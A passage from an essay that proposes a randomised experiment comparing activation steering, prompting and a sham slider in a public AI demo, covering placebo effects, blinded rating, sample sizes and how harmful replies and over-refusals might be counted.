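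The sham group is necessary because a new reply may be better by chance, and because people respond to believing they have a control. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* describes an experiment in which buttons that only appeared to regulate social media content increased people's feelings of control and trust in the system. A warning may not remove such effects. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system even when the researchers told them to expect poor performance.

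Each visitor could make up to five attempts and choose one final reply. The log would include every attempt, and the analysis would include people who gave up. Raters would see the request, the stated goal and the final reply, without knowing which group it came from. They would judge separately whether the reply met the goal, answered the request and was factually accurate. The accuracy rating would catch errors like those in Goodfire's pirate experiment.

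If prompting meets 60% of goals and steering meets 50%, a study would need about 390 visitors per group, or 1,170 across three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Two raters who each spent a minute on every final reply would need 39 hours combined. Comparing all three groups with the same confidence would take somewhat more visitors, but a popular demo could probably attract them.

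If steering did better than the sham but no better than prompting, steering would work, but a developer could get the same result from a prompt. If visitors in all three groups felt equally in control while raters preferred the steered replies, the feeling of control would be a poor measure of what the slider did. Inviting visitors back a month later would show how much of their interest came from novelty. The operator should also ask visitors who left the slider alone why they did so, since they may have liked the reply as it was.

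Random assignment would make the groups comparable, but the visitors might still not be typical of the public. The experiment would also be a poor test of safety-relevant behaviour, because few visitors would ask for anything dangerous and their satisfaction would be the wrong measure. To test that behaviour, the operator would need to choose a set of harmful and harmless requests in advance, run them at the same steering strength, and count both the harmful replies and the harmless requests that the model refused.
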